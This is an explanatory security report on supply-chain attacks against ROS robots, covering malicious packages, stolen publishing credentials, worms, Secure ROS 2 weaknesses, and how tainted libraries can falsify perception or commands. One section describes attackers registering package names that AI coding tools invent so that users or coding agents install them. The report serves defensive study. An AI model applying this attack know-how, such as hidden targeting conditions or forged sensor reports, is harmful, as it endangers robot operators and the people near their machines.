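An attacker can also publish a new package instead of targeting an existing project. Xu, Zhang and Bao (2021) tested this on ROS in *Risk Analysis and Policy Enforcement of Function Interactions in Robot Apps*. They wrote two packages for the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in teaching and research. One helped a person steer the robot by remote control and stopped it when the laser scanner detected an obstacle too close. The other displayed the state of the robot and its nodes. Both packages worked as described but also contained malicious code.

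ROS accepted the packages and listed them publicly from 5 December 2020 until at least the time of writing. Someone on the ROS side had to accept the proposal, but Xu and colleagues found that the platform did not check submitted code for security. They do not mention any reviewer asking what the packages did. This is consistent with the index's published requirements. The researchers then downloaded the packages as another developer would and installed them on their own robot.

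To protect other users, the researchers made the code act only on a machine with their robot's network hardware address. It also waited for a particular minute of the hour, which would make the fault harder to connect with the installation. A real attacker could use similar conditions to hit one company's robots and leave everyone else's working normally.

In the first attack, a malicious node in the collision-prevention package kept publishing "turn right" on cmd_vel, the topic that the navigation software used for its speed commands. The navigation software was driving the robot straight along a corridor at the time. The motor-control node accepted commands from both, and the robot crashed. In the second attack, the monitoring package sent a new destination in an area with poor Wi-Fi. The robot drove there, lost its connection to the server that did part of its computing, and stopped. Xu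 and colleagues ran the third attack only in simulation because it could have caused damage. It raised the robot's speed limit from 0.22 to 2 m/s, too fast for its image recognition to keep up, and the simulated robot hit an obstacle.

The researchers also built a defence, RTron, which adds coordination nodes that control which messages pass between other nodes. For the crash in the corridor, they gave the navigation node's commands priority over the steering tool's, and the false turns no longer interrupted the drive. For the false destination, they added a rule that blocked goals in the area with poor reception. For the speed attack, they fixed the maximum speed at 0.22 m/s.

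RTron also scanned robot programs for places where such interference was possible. It found 198 risky interactions across two demonstration programs and two large self-driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. Ten coordination nodes added only about 5 milliseconds between sensing and action.

These results show that the policies worked against attacks their designers already knew about. Someone had to decide in advance which node should get priority and where the robot should not go. If the malicious code had been inside the navigation node, the priority rule would have favoured it. Xu and colleagues assume that the operating system and the core ROS libraries are sound, and that a malicious node cannot take over an honest one. A compromised library breaks that assumption, because its code runs inside whichever node loads it. The speed limit is the most robust of the three measures because it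 applies to commands from any source, provided the attacker cannot change the limit or bypass the coordination node.

The study does not show that strangers would have installed the packages. Getting them to do so is the hard part of this route, because a new package starts with no users. But robot developers are used to judging code on little information. Of the 941 repositories that Xu and colleagues collected from one ROS 1 distribution, 340 did not describe their function in their documentation. A well-documented tool for a popular robot might look more trustworthy than much of the other code available.

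### Names that AI coding tools invent

Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for people, or their coding agents, to install the package. A traditional lookalike package, such as Sharp7Extend (covered later), relies on the reputation of the real library it imitates, but an invented name does not need a real library to copy because victims get the name from the model.

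In *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often language models name packages that do not exist when writing code. They had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked every package named. Of 2.23 million mentions, 19.7% referred to nonexistent packages, with more than 205,000 different names among them. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and about 22% for open models.

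An attacker also needs the model to invent the same name again. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each, and found that 43% of the names appeared every time and 39% never reappeared. An attacker could therefore query a popular model, collect the names that recur and register them.

Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security had already shown that people would install a package whose name came from a language model's mistake. He noticed that models recommended a Python package called "huggingface-cli". Hugging Face has a command-line tool of that name, but it came in a package with a different name. Lanyado uploaded an empty, harmless package under the invented name in late 2023. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and he found the mistaken instruction to install it in the public documentation of an Alibaba research project.

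The rates in Spracklen's study apply to models from 2023 and 2024, and current models probably do better. Coding agents can also look up a name before installing it, but the lookup only catches names that nobody has registered. Once an attacker has published the package, the agent finds a real entry with a plausible description and has to judge whether the package is trustworthy.

Attackers can register package names that language models make up. Robot developers face this risk mainly on PyPI and npm, where anyone can register an unclaimed name in minutes. If a model makes up a ROS package, APT won't find it on the official ROS servers. To register that name, an attacker would have to submit it to the ROS index and wait for a person to review it, although the reviewer would mostly check the licence and description.

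### What small robotics teams are most open to

These routes depend heavily on how many people maintain a package. *It Takes a Village to Build a Robot*, a 2020 paper by Sophia Kolak and colleagues, analysed three years of data on ROS packages and their dependencies. The most widely used packages belonged to a small cluster of working groups, each focused on one area of robotics. Those groups were growing more slowly than the rest of ROS, which was coming to depend on them more. Expertise is part of the difficulty, since a specialist in computer vision may rely on a motor-control package without being able to review or repair it.

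Newer figures suggest a similar spread outside the core. In the set of ROS-related repositories that Shen and colleagues collected for their 2026 study, owners had an average of about 1.5 repositories each. This doesn't show how many maintainers each repository has, because an owner can be a company with a hundred engineers or a student with one project. Still, it seems unlikely that most of these repositories have several people reading every change.

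For a ROS package with one maintainer, the most serious danger looks like the approach used against XZ, in which an attacker earns the maintainer's trust and then gains control of the project. A lone maintainer has good reason to welcome competent help, and nobody else is there to question a change of control. The attack could also go much faster than it did with XZ, since a small robotics package has few users watching and no distribution security teams examining each release. AI coding tools reduce the work of supplying a steady stream of useful patches, which used to be the most laborious part of the deception. An attacker who stole the maintainer's GitHub token, which may never expire, could do without the maintainer's trust.

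The automated routes matter more for robotics libraries on PyPI. A small team often relies on a publishing job that one member set up long ago, using shared steps that nobody has reviewed since. The core ROS projects use the same kind of automation, but their maintainers began responding to the tj-actions compromise the same evening. A volunteer with a teaching job might not have read the warning until the following week.

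Attackers who publish new packages or use invented names do not need an existing team to make a mistake. They target the developers who choose what to install, so a small robot company is at risk even if every library it already uses has excellent maintainers. These attacks are easy to attempt, but each one starts with no users, whereas a hijacked package already has users and may reach their robots with the next routine update.

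## How one tainted library reaches many robots

A tainted library spreads mostly through other people's dependencies and updates. Attackers can also use stolen passwords and publishing keys to taint more libraries, and a compromised robot may be able to attack others within radio range.

### Reach through dependencies

The reach of a library is the set of products that depend on it, directly or through any number of other packages. The warehouse robot, for example, is in the reach of Nav2, BehaviorTree.CPP and ZeroMQ.

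In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) measured how many other packages each npm package could affect, counting packages instead of finished products. In April 2018 npm had 676,539 packages with about 4.5 million direct dependencies between them. An average package could affect about 230 others, but each of the top five could affect between 134,774 and 166,086, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the index. Each of 391 maintainers could affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 maintainers together could have affected over half of npm.

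The same study estimated that someone who installed an average package also trusted about 80 others. This average should equal the earlier figure of 230, because each pair in which one package depends on another adds one to both totals. The difference suggests that the researchers averaged over different sets of packages, so both numbers are best treated as rough estimates.

Later measurements vary widely with the method. For Python, *PyPitfall* (2025) gives an average of 2.6 direct and 129.6 indirect dependencies across 378,573 packages on PyPI, but it counts a package each time it appears in the chain. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) examined 50 popular projects from each of ten languages' package indexes and found an average of 10.2 dependencies for Python and 83.7 for npm. A popular Python project therefore probably brings in closer to ten different packages than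 to 130. On npm, a single flaw can still reach a very large number of packages. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) traced one known flaw to 24,882.

Kolak and colleagues measured how much other ROS code relies on the core working groups. They found 230,488 ROS packages on GitHub in 2019, almost none of which had been released through the ROS index. Of these, 82% used ROS packages only from those groups. The group that maintains the most basic packages had 25 official members, and its packages accounted for about 1.54 million of the 2.23 million dependencies in the data, or 69%. These figures count only direct dependencies in ROS 1, so they understate reach and may not match ROS 2 closely.

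In the distribution that Kolak and colleagues studied, only 1.8% of dependencies specified a version. For the rest, the ROS installer installed the latest release. A tainted release of a core package would therefore have reached most new installations of the packages that depended on it, without any change to those packages.

### One flaw in two industrial robot drivers

Mayoral-Vilches, Pinzger and colleagues (2020), in *Can ROS be used securely in industry?*, tested what a problem in one core package could do to industrial robots. They ran a red-team exercise, in which researchers act as attackers with a set goal, on a laboratory model of an assembly line. Much of the line was simulated, and it had six robot arms made by Universal Robots. They followed published guidance for industrial security and divided the network into five levels, with the office computers separated from the machines.

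The team chose an accidental flaw in actionlib, a package that ROS programs use to start, follow and cancel longer tasks, such as moving an arm to a position. One of its tools read incoming text unsafely, so specially written text could run as code. Two open-source drivers for the arms depended on actionlib and so inherited the flaw. These drivers ran on the control stations for four of the six arms.

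The attack went through the central control station, which coordinated the ROS network. The researchers assumed an intruder had already taken over a developer's computer. From that computer, they used the flaw to run their own code on the central station, which let them command five of the six arms. The separation between network levels didn't stop them, because the central station had permission to contact the machines below it.

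Two of those five arms had a commercial protection product on their controllers. It let the commands through because they came from control stations that it had learned to trust. The product did protect the sixth arm, which was not connected to the ROS network. (Alias Robotics, the company that makes the product, employed two of the researchers.)

The attack worked only if the developer's computer and the central station had already exchanged login keys, a practice the researchers describe as common but insecure, and someone entered a message in the tool's window. A tainted actionlib, which the team did not test, would need neither, since its code would run whenever a program used the library.

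Open Robotics accepted a fix within 30 hours of receiving it, but each robot owner still had to install it. The actionlib package was also widely used. In *Number of total .deb package downloads of all released ROS 1 packages*, peci1 (2022) counted 3.7 million actionlib downloads for the last two ROS 1 distributions, close to the 4.0 million for the most downloaded package. Several core packages have similar totals, probably because people install them together.

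### The chance of picking up a tainted version

A robot in a library's reach is not necessarily infected, because it also has to fetch the library while the tainted version is available. Let T be the exposure window, the time during which people can download that version, and let τ be the average time between a machine's updates. If updates come at random moments at a steady average rate, the chance that a machine makes none during the window is exp(−T/τ). The chance that it picks up the tainted version is therefore

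P = 1 − exp(−T/τ).

During a three-hour window, a server that fetches new packages every hour on average has a 1 − exp(−3), or 95%, chance of fetching the tainted version. For a robot that updates every 30 days on average, T/τ is 3/720 and the chance is 0.4%. The table also includes the windows of two attacks described earlier. The update rates are invented for illustration.

| Exposure window | Hourly updates | Daily updates | Monthly updates |
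|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 95% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 12 hours, as for the first tainted Ultralytics version | Over 99.9% | 39% | 1.7% |
| 35 days, roughly as for XZ Utils | Almost certain | Almost certain | 69% |

These figures assume that every update installs the newest version of the library and that the timing of updates is unrelated to the attack. The XZ row describes a machine that installed the tainted releases directly, which users of stable Linux versions did not. Updating on a fixed schedule would change little for the robots, and the monthly robot's chance of updating during a three-hour window would stay at about 0.4%. A server that updated every hour would be certain to update during that window.

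Many machines also stay on a version their owners have chosen instead of installing the newest one. For these machines, τ is the time between deliberate version changes, which may be much longer than the time between updates.

The ROS release process could leave a tainted package available for weeks, since the main repository normally changes only every two to four weeks. If nobody replaced the package until the next release round, a robot that updated monthly from that repository would have a 37% to 61% chance of installing it. An urgent replacement would shorten this period, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

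### One build for a whole fleet

Suppose 100,000 robots each fetch their own packages once a month on average. A tainted version available for three hours would infect about 416 of them. Because the robots update independently, the actual number would almost always be between about 350 and 480, spread over many owners.

Now suppose the same robots come from 50 makers with 2,000 robots each. Every maker builds one new system image a month and installs it on its whole fleet. Each image has the same 0.4% chance of containing the tainted version, so the expected number of infected robots is still about 416. But there is an exp(−50 × 3/720), or 81%, chance that no maker builds an image during the window, in which case no robot is infected. There is a 19% chance that at least one whole fleet gets the tainted library, and about a 2% chance that two or more do.

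All of these numbers are invented. The example assumes that the makers build at independent random times, always use the newest version, fail to find the malicious code in testing and send every image to every robot. A maker that updates a few robots first could stop before the rest were affected. But several makers might rebuild their images as soon as a popular library announced a new release, and they could then all pick up the same tainted version on the same day.

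A robot maker's development computers are more exposed than its robots. Automated test servers may install packages many times a day, so in this model they resemble the hourly server. Most of their builds never reach a customer, but the servers often hold passwords and keys that an attacker can use elsewhere.

### Stolen publishing credentials

In March 2026 attackers moved from one open-source project to the next by stealing credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that computers use to verify identity. They started with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. An intruder had obtained a token for the project in late February. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some that still worked.

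On 19 March the attacker published a tainted version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, the shared build step that runs Trivy on GitHub. As with tj-actions, even projects that had stayed on an old label received the altered code. People could download the tainted program for about 3 hours 20 minutes and the build step for about 12 hours. The altered step collected credentials from the build machine before running the normal scan, so a developer who looked at the result would have seen nothing odd. Three days later the attacker got back in and published two more tainted versions as Docker images.

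The theft led to attacks on two PyPI packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. LiteLLM lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface, and Telnyx gives access to a phone and messaging service. PyPI's *Incident Report* puts the exposure windows at 2 hours 32 minutes for LiteLLM and 3 hours 42 minutes for Telnyx. More than an hour passed before anyone reported the problem in either package.

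Users downloaded the tainted LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times. Like the ROS figures, this counts downloads, not separate machines. PyPI compared the count with the library's usual 15 to 20 million installations a week and estimated that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. By the formula above, a server that fetched the newest version hourly would have had a 92% chance of getting the malicious code, compared with about 0.35% for a robot that did so monthly.

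By 27 March, *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 2026) also listed tools from the security company Checkmarx and packages from five npm publishers. The attackers wanted access to cloud accounts. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, found that they had stolen a European Commission cloud key through Trivy on the first day of the attack. The Commission's security staff received their first alerts on 24 March. Data from at least 29 other EU bodies may have been affected. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reported the security company Mandiant's estimate that the campaign had hit more than 1,000 environments of online software services.

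A robot maker that used Trivy to check its system images that evening could have exposed every secret on its build machine to the attacker. If those secrets included the key for signing fleet updates, the attacker might have been able to send code to robots that had never used any of the tainted packages.

Shai-Hulud, a family of worms (malicious programs that copy themselves from one victim to the next), automates this kind of theft. When a developer installs a tainted package, the worm searches the developer's computer for publishing credentials, uses them to release tainted versions of that developer's own packages, and repeats the process with whoever installs those.

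Sonatype's *A History of Software Supply Chain Attacks* records more than 180 compromised npm packages in the first wave, which came in September 2025, and thousands of malicious packages in November. More waves followed in the spring of 2026, and another in August affected 2,225 package versions. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one package can have several tainted versions and the attackers created some of the November packages themselves.

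SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counts 404 tainted versions across more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages in the automated wave of 11 May 2026. The attackers released nearly all of the npm versions within five hours. One of the packages was named "@uipath/robot", but UiPath's robots are programs that automate office work.

The PyPI part of that wave was more relevant to physical robots. In the package that SafeDep recovered, the malicious code ran when a program loaded the library, and only on Linux, which most robots use. The other package was Mistral AI's official Python library, which a robot could plausibly use to interpret spoken instructions.

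A worm of this kind would spread more slowly through ROS packages. It could steal a maintainer's GitHub token and change the source code immediately, but someone at the ROS index would still have to accept each new version. That delay would give people time to hear about an outbreak. It would not help much against a single malicious release, which would look like any other proposal from the same maintainer.

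### From one robot to another

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness in the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids, all made by the Chinese company Unitree. Owners use Bluetooth to connect these robots to Wi-Fi. The secret keys that protected the Bluetooth connection were the same on every robot, so anyone who had extracted them from one could get past the protection on another. A second mistake in the set-up program then let an attacker within Bluetooth range run commands with full control of the robot's main computer.

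The researchers showed that they could take over individual robots this way. They inferred that the attack could also spread without human help, since a compromised robot has its own Bluetooth radio and could search for other Unitree robots nearby. They did not report an outbreak. Unitree announced a few days later that it had completed most of the fixes.

Press reports from that December describe a more worm-like attack, staged as a demonstration at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai. Researchers hijacked a humanoid robot and used it to attack a second robot over a short-range wireless link, although the second robot was not connected to any network. The demonstration involved only two robots and may not have used the weakness that Makris and Finisterre found.

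The Unitree weakness was an accidental flaw, not a tainted library, but an attacker could combine the two. Planted code that arrived in one robot's update would already be inside the building, behind the firewall and within radio range of robots that had never installed the update. To spread, it would need a flaw that the other robots shared, and each infected robot would have to infect more than one other, on average, before someone cleaned it. That seems possible in a warehouse with 40 identical robots that pass each other all day, but much less likely in a laboratory with only one.

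Robots may also reach one another through an ordinary network. ROS 2 robots usually exchange messages using a communication standard called DDS. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites work by Alias Robotics that documented about 15 serious flaws in DDS software and found more than 643 DDS services reachable from the internet in 34 countries. Some of these services may have had nothing to do with robots, because other industries also use DDS. Still, a DDS service reachable from the internet is probably also open to any compromised machine on its own network.

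### Many victims or a chosen few

An attacker who has tainted a library can try to attack everyone who installs it, or keep the malicious code inactive except on selected machines. The March 2026 attack on axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, took the first approach. An attacker tricked the library's maintainer into giving up control of an account, then published versions that brought in a hidden malicious package. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) attributes the attack to a North Korean group.

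npm removed the tainted versions within three hours, but axios has more than 100 million downloads a week. At an even rate, that is about 1.8 million in three hours, though many of those downloads would have been of older versions. Google's security teams helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries. The malicious update also spread to several of the packages that depend on axios. Dependencies can hide such a library very effectively: *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) found axios in 3,413 add-ons for AI agents, and 98% of them had it only through another component.

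The attackers who got into SolarWinds in 2020 were more selective. They hid malicious code in official updates to Orion, the company's network-monitoring software for businesses and governments. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) notes that the code delayed its activation. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed it. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, well under 1% of those customers. Most customers therefore had no intruder to notice, and the operation lasted for months before the security company FireEye discovered it in December 2020.

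The 2018 attack on event-stream, a small JavaScript package, was aimed only at Copay, a bitcoin wallet. The package's maintainer had handed it over to a stranger who offered to help. The stranger added a dependency containing encrypted code that could decrypt itself only inside Copay and did nothing in any other product. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that event-stream reached 5,466 other npm packages, and that 1,165 packages had at least as much reach. The attacker needed a library that Copay used, not one of the most popular ones. The malicious code stayed available for more than six weeks, until developers investigated an unexplained warning message.

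An attacker could target robots in the same way, as Xu and colleagues did when they limited their test packages to their own robot. Everyone else who installed the library would have the malicious code, but it would never run.

Being selective also gives the attacker more time, because fewer people see anything wrong. Vanderlee and Carrera note that defenders usually find malicious open-source packages much faster than compromises like the one at SolarWinds. If a tainted version stays available for 46 days, about as long as the one that targeted Copay, the chance that a robot updating monthly will install it rises from 0.4% to 78%. Slow updates protect well against attacks that people discover within hours, but much less against attacks designed to stay hidden.

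### Slow updates and long infections

Robots often update slowly for good reasons. A new version can change how a machine moves, so a careful maker tests it first, and a warehouse may not want to stop its robots during a busy season. Some robots are switched off for weeks or work without a network connection. Slow updating makes a robot less likely to fetch a tainted version that is available only briefly, but an infected robot may also wait a long time for a clean version.

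Slower updates cause fewer but longer infections, and in the model these two effects cancel exactly if each robot's next update removes the malicious code completely. Among the 100,000 robots that update independently, a three-hour window with monthly updates infects 416 robots for about 30 days each, a total of roughly 300,000 robot-hours. With hourly updates it infects about 95,000 robots, most of them for only two or three hours, and the total is again roughly 300,000 robot-hours.

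Which outcome is better depends on what the malicious code does. Code that steals passwords needs only seconds, so it helps to have fewer infected machines. Code that waits for a certain date, or for a robot to enter a certain building, is more dangerous on a machine that keeps it for a month. The owner also has more time to find and remove it, but that helps only if someone knows to look.

Irregular updates make some of these infections last much longer than the average suggests. A fleet that averages 30 days between updates may include robots that update every week and others that have gone a year without updating. A neglected robot that installed a tainted version just before another long gap could still be running it long after the other robots had removed it.

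Locking versions can cause the same problem. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a project with a locked list of versions does not receive fixes until someone updates the list. A robot maker that locked its list during the exposure window and stored its own copies of the packages would keep installing the tainted version on every new robot.

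## What tainted code can do inside a robot

The harm a tainted library can do on a robot depends mainly on which program loads it. Linux normally stops one program from reading or changing another's memory, but a library shares the memory and permissions of the program that loads it. In the warehouse robot's detector node, a tainted image decoder could therefore alter the list of detected objects, even though a different library runs the neural network. It could also connect to the network and open any file that the node's user account can open.

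The account also stops code in the detector from rewriting the operating system or reading other accounts' private files, unless the node runs with administrator rights or the attacker knows a second flaw. If the maker runs every node under one account, which is convenient, this does little to protect the robot's own software.

Some libraries run in many nodes at once. ROS 2 programs in different languages send their messages through a common core library, so malicious code in that library would run in the camera driver, the detector, the planner and motor control.

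### From the camera to the wheels

The least noticeable use of this access is to steal data. A tainted vision library handles every picture the robot takes, and could send copies out while the robot worked normally. A few weeks of pictures would show a lot about a customer's stock, layout and staff. The maker can choose which nodes receive the pictures, but Pandya, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Decentralized Information-Flow Control for ROS2* that ROS 2 gives a program poor control over what other programs do with its data afterwards.

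Stopping the robot is also easy, since a library can crash the node that loaded it. If the detector stops sending output, a well-designed planner halts the robot. That costs the warehouse money, but people notice at once. Shen and colleagues describe a less obvious attack, in which malicious code garbles a robot's reports on finished work. Whoever checks the reports may then reject good work or order repeated diagnostics.

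False commands let the attacker control the robot's movement directly. Malicious code in the planner could send the robot down a closed aisle or raise the speed on cmd_vel. In motor control, it could ignore a correct command to slow down, and no later node would catch it. But false commands tend to leave traces in the log. If the log shows a person three metres ahead and a command to drive at 2 m/s, an engineer can see that something went wrong between the detector and the wheels.

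False perceptions may leave no such contradiction. If the tainted library removes the person from the detector's list, the planner correctly computes a path through an aisle that appears empty, and motor control correctly follows it, so the messages after the detector all agree. To find the fault, someone would have to compare the list with the camera picture, which would work only if the robot had saved the picture and the library had not altered it too.

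### Who can publish on a topic

Malicious code can drive a robot's wheels from outside the planner. ROS 2 nodes find each other automatically over the network, and by default they can publish on a topic without authenticating. During development, this lets an engineer take over from the planner with a joystick and a laptop. But a tainted library in the robot's battery monitor could also publish velocity commands on cmd_vel. Motor control cannot simply filter out messages from the battery monitor, because ROS 2 messages contain no information about who published them, as Deng, Xu and colleagues observed in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022). *Who Controls Your Robot?*, by Goerke, Timmermann and Baumgart, concluded that neither ROS 1 nor ROS 2 protects against attackers on the network in its default configuration.

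Secure ROS 2 gives the nodes identities. The robot's owner sets up a certificate authority, whose key signs the certificates of all legitimate participants. Each participant also gets a signed permission file listing the topics it may publish on or read. Participants check each other's certificates and permissions before they exchange messages, and can encrypt the messages. The owner could then let the battery monitor publish the charge level but not speed commands, and a visitor's laptop could not join.

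These rules apply to an enclave, which Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* defines as one or more processes that share an identity and access rules. If the maker puts the battery monitor and the planner in the same enclave to save work, the monitor also gets the planner's rights.

### How many robots use Secure ROS 2

Nobody appears to have published a count of robots that run Secure ROS 2, but the defaults suggest that many do not. According to ROS 2's security documentation, the protections stay off until the owner switches them on, even if all the necessary files are present. Once they are on, a node with a faulty security set-up still starts unprotected unless the owner has also chosen strict enforcement, so an owner could easily believe that every node was protected when one was not.

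Survey evidence is only indirect. Castilho collected 103 valid answers from ROS users in 2022, and they ranked security surprisingly low among important features. "Secure by design" was one of the least common reasons for adopting ROS 2. About half the respondents had used ROS only in academic projects, where an attack may seem unlikely, so operators of commercial fleets may have different priorities.

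The protections also take effort and slow the robot's messages. In one test that Castilho cites, Secure ROS 2 sometimes almost doubled the delay. *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (Sakib, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which developers turned the protections off for such reasons.

Information about warehouses is particularly scarce. In an August 2026 ROS forum post, *Do warehouse AMR operators actually monitor their fleets for security in production?*, RoboticsTehnologis asked whether anyone watched working fleets for attacks or whether operators relied on protections such as Secure ROS 2. The reply gave no figures but mentioned that the Open Source Robotics Alliance, which governs the ROS project, was about to start work on improving security. Use of such protections seems likely to be low, especially in research, but the evidence doesn't support a percentage.

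### When an authorised program is compromised

Even a perfect Secure ROS 2 set-up would not stop a tainted library inside the detector. Secure ROS 2 checks where a message comes from and whether anyone has changed it on the way, but not whether the message is true. The library removes the person from the list before it enters the protected channel. Secure ROS 2 then encrypts the false list and delivers it to the planner, which accepts it because it came from the detector.

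The security features of DDS, on which Secure ROS 2 depends, are designed on the assumption that the operating system and supporting libraries are sound, and they don't keep checking. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar criticised this assumption in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019) and exploited it in two ways. They used a program to spy on OpenSSL, the library that does the encryption, and they altered a settings file that specifies where the robot keeps its sensitive security data.

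In 2026 Shen and colleagues tested a compromised program on a Franka arm, a robot common in research laboratories. Their malicious code ran alongside the authorised robot software with ordinary user rights. It changed the commands to the arm and replaced the arm's reports with those of a simulated arm doing the assigned job. In all 200 attempts, 100 with Secure ROS 2 and 100 without it, the real arm made unauthorised movements while the operator's screen showed a normal pick-and-place task.

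The paper also tested four automatic checks on the reported joint movements, and the false data passed them in 87% to 100% of attempts. The most effective check, a small model trained on how real readings vary over time, caught only 13% of the attacks. Timing also did little to reveal the attacks, because message delay varied by only a few milliseconds (the paper gives 2, 3 or 4 in different places), compared with the 33 milliseconds between joint readings.

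The set-up favoured the attacker, because whoever checked the arm's work had no independent sensor monitoring it. The researchers also faked only a final photograph, because faking convincing live video from several cameras would have been impractical. Someone standing beside the arm would have seen what it was doing. Shen and colleagues suggest having trusted hardware at the sensor sign each reading as it is taken. In the warehouse robot, this would protect the camera picture, but the detector computes its list of people afterwards, so a tainted library in the detector could still falsify the list.

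### The QCar2 experiment

An attacker can also steal an authorised program's credentials and use them from another machine. Sakib and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 on a Quanser QCar2, a scale-model self-driving car for teaching and research. The car drove a route with four stop signs. A neural network found the signs in camera images, and a control node used the detections to command the motor and steering. Every node had its own Secure ROS 2 enclave. The car and its control station shared a private network without general internet access.

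The researchers acted as a third-party distributor and supplied a tampered package containing the tools that create Secure ROS 2 credentials. The tools worked as usual but also sent copies of the new keys, certificates and permission files to the attacker's machine on the same network. With the stolen files, that machine could list all the protected topics, none of which had been visible to it before, and the other nodes accepted it as a legitimate participant.

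In each test, the machine published false messages on one topic 60 times a second. The genuine messages continued, but the false ones dominated the topic, and the control node acted on them. The paper reports five effects.

| False message | Effect on the car |
|---|---|
| Command for no throttle | It braked and halted although the way was clear |
| Command for full throttle | It accelerated suddenly and crashed at high speed |
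| Command to steer to one side | It turned abruptly and left its route |
| Stop sign nearer than in reality | It stopped too early |
| Stop sign farther away than in reality | It failed to stop at the sign, with a risk of collision |

In the two stop-sign tests the control node worked correctly, but on a false distance.

The experiment shows convincingly that stolen credentials get an attacker past Secure ROS 2, which follows from the design, since other nodes can check only the credentials. It is much weaker evidence of how reliably an attacker could produce the physical effects, because each row of the results table describes a single trial with one small vehicle, and the paper gives no repeats or failure rate. The paper also shows signs of haste. The table lists the false steering command under the stop-sign topic, which looks like a mistake, and the text names laser scans as a target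 but reports no result for them.

The attack also required someone to install the security tools from a third party instead of the official ROS servers, then use them to create new credentials. The attacker needed a machine on the car's private network to receive the stolen files and send the false messages. In a warehouse, that machine could be an office computer or another robot, but the attacker would usually have to break into it separately.

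Sakib and colleagues write that the attack applies to any robot that uses Secure ROS 2. That is probably right for the theft, though the credentials would be harder to steal if the maker created them on a computer with no network connection. According to ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore*, this is how makers typically create the certificate authority for a production system. Under the same guide, a fleet can share one authority. If that authority's private key leaked, the attacker could create identities that every robot in the fleet would trust. The physical effects would still depend on each robot's control software and its other protections.

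### Weaknesses in Secure ROS 2 itself

Deng and colleagues looked for ways around Secure ROS 2 that did not require stolen credentials. They built a formal model of how ROS 2 nodes communicate, then used a program called a model checker to search for situations that broke the security rules. They assumed the attacker fully controlled one legitimate robot in a group, for example through a malicious package, and found four weaknesses.

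| Weakness | What a malicious robot could do | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Old permission files stayed valid | Keep a copy and regain access that the owner had withdrawn | ROS 2 has supported certificate revocation lists since Humble, in 2022 |
| New permissions took effect only when a node restarted | Refuse to restart the node and keep its old access | Deng and colleagues report no specific fix |
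| Default settings signed some network traffic without encrypting it | Work out which nodes used which topics | Patches existed in 2022 but were not in the main version of ROS 2 |
| Permission files were readable and often listed more than a node needed | Learn about other nodes' access and security settings | Owners can write narrower files |

A revocation list names certificates that participants should no longer accept. It closes the first gap only if the owner keeps it current and distributes it to the robots. Deng and colleagues state in their summary that the latest version of Secure ROS 2 includes their suggested mitigation, but they later explain that this meant instructions for revoking certificates by hand. No automatic solution existed yet.

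The weaknesses were tested in simulation and on three TurtleBot3 robots in a model of an Amazon warehouse. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot kept its access to doors in areas it had already left and closed them on other robots. In a simulated clinic, the attacker recorded the other robots' locations every minute and worked out what they were doing. In the test with real robots, one robot sent the central planner false positions for another, and the planner computed a wrong path. The misled robot crashed into walls and other robots if its obstacle avoidance was off. If obstacle avoidance was on, the robot stopped because its sensor readings contradicted the planner's orders.

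Researchers later found a more serious flaw in some DDS implementations, which checked permission files incorrectly. An attacker could create malicious nodes with valid certificates and take full control of a protected network. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-24010* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8.2 out of 10, and NVD's *CVE-2023-24012 Detail* describes the same kind of fault in almost identical words. The flaw is probably related to a problem that Sakib and colleagues mention, in which a node can sign its own permissions if the same authority handles both identities and permissions. The ROS 2 tools create a single authority for both by default. Ubuntu's record still marked Fast DDS, a messaging implementation widely used with ROS 2, as needing evaluation in version 26.04, so it is unclear whether that version is vulnerable.

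A tainted library in the planner would not need these flaws, because the planner already has permission to command the wheels. Tainted code in the battery monitor could use the flaws to get the same permission.

### What planted code needs to know about a robot

An attacker can write code that crashes a node without knowing anything about the robot. To make the robot do something in particular, the attacker has to find the right topic, write a valid message and know how the robot will react. The false distances in the QCar2 experiment, for instance, worked because the researchers knew how far from a sign the control node started to brake.

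Standard ROS message formats provide much of this knowledge. The usual velocity message gives forward speed in metres per second and turning speed in radians per second, whether the robot is a small TurtleBot or a 600 kg machine. Laser scans, camera images and joint positions have standard formats too. Code that raised every forward speed could therefore affect robots from many makers without modification. It might not need the topic names in advance, since any node in default ROS 2 can list them. Secure ROS 2 hides that list from outsiders, but a library inside the planner can still access the names of the topics the planner uses.

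The formats don't show how a particular machine will respond. A higher speed command has no effect if the motor drives enforce a lower limit, and it may do no harm in an empty aisle. To write code that removes people from the detector's list, an attacker has to know which label the detector uses for a person. That is easy to look up for a published model, but a maker that trains its own model can choose different labels.

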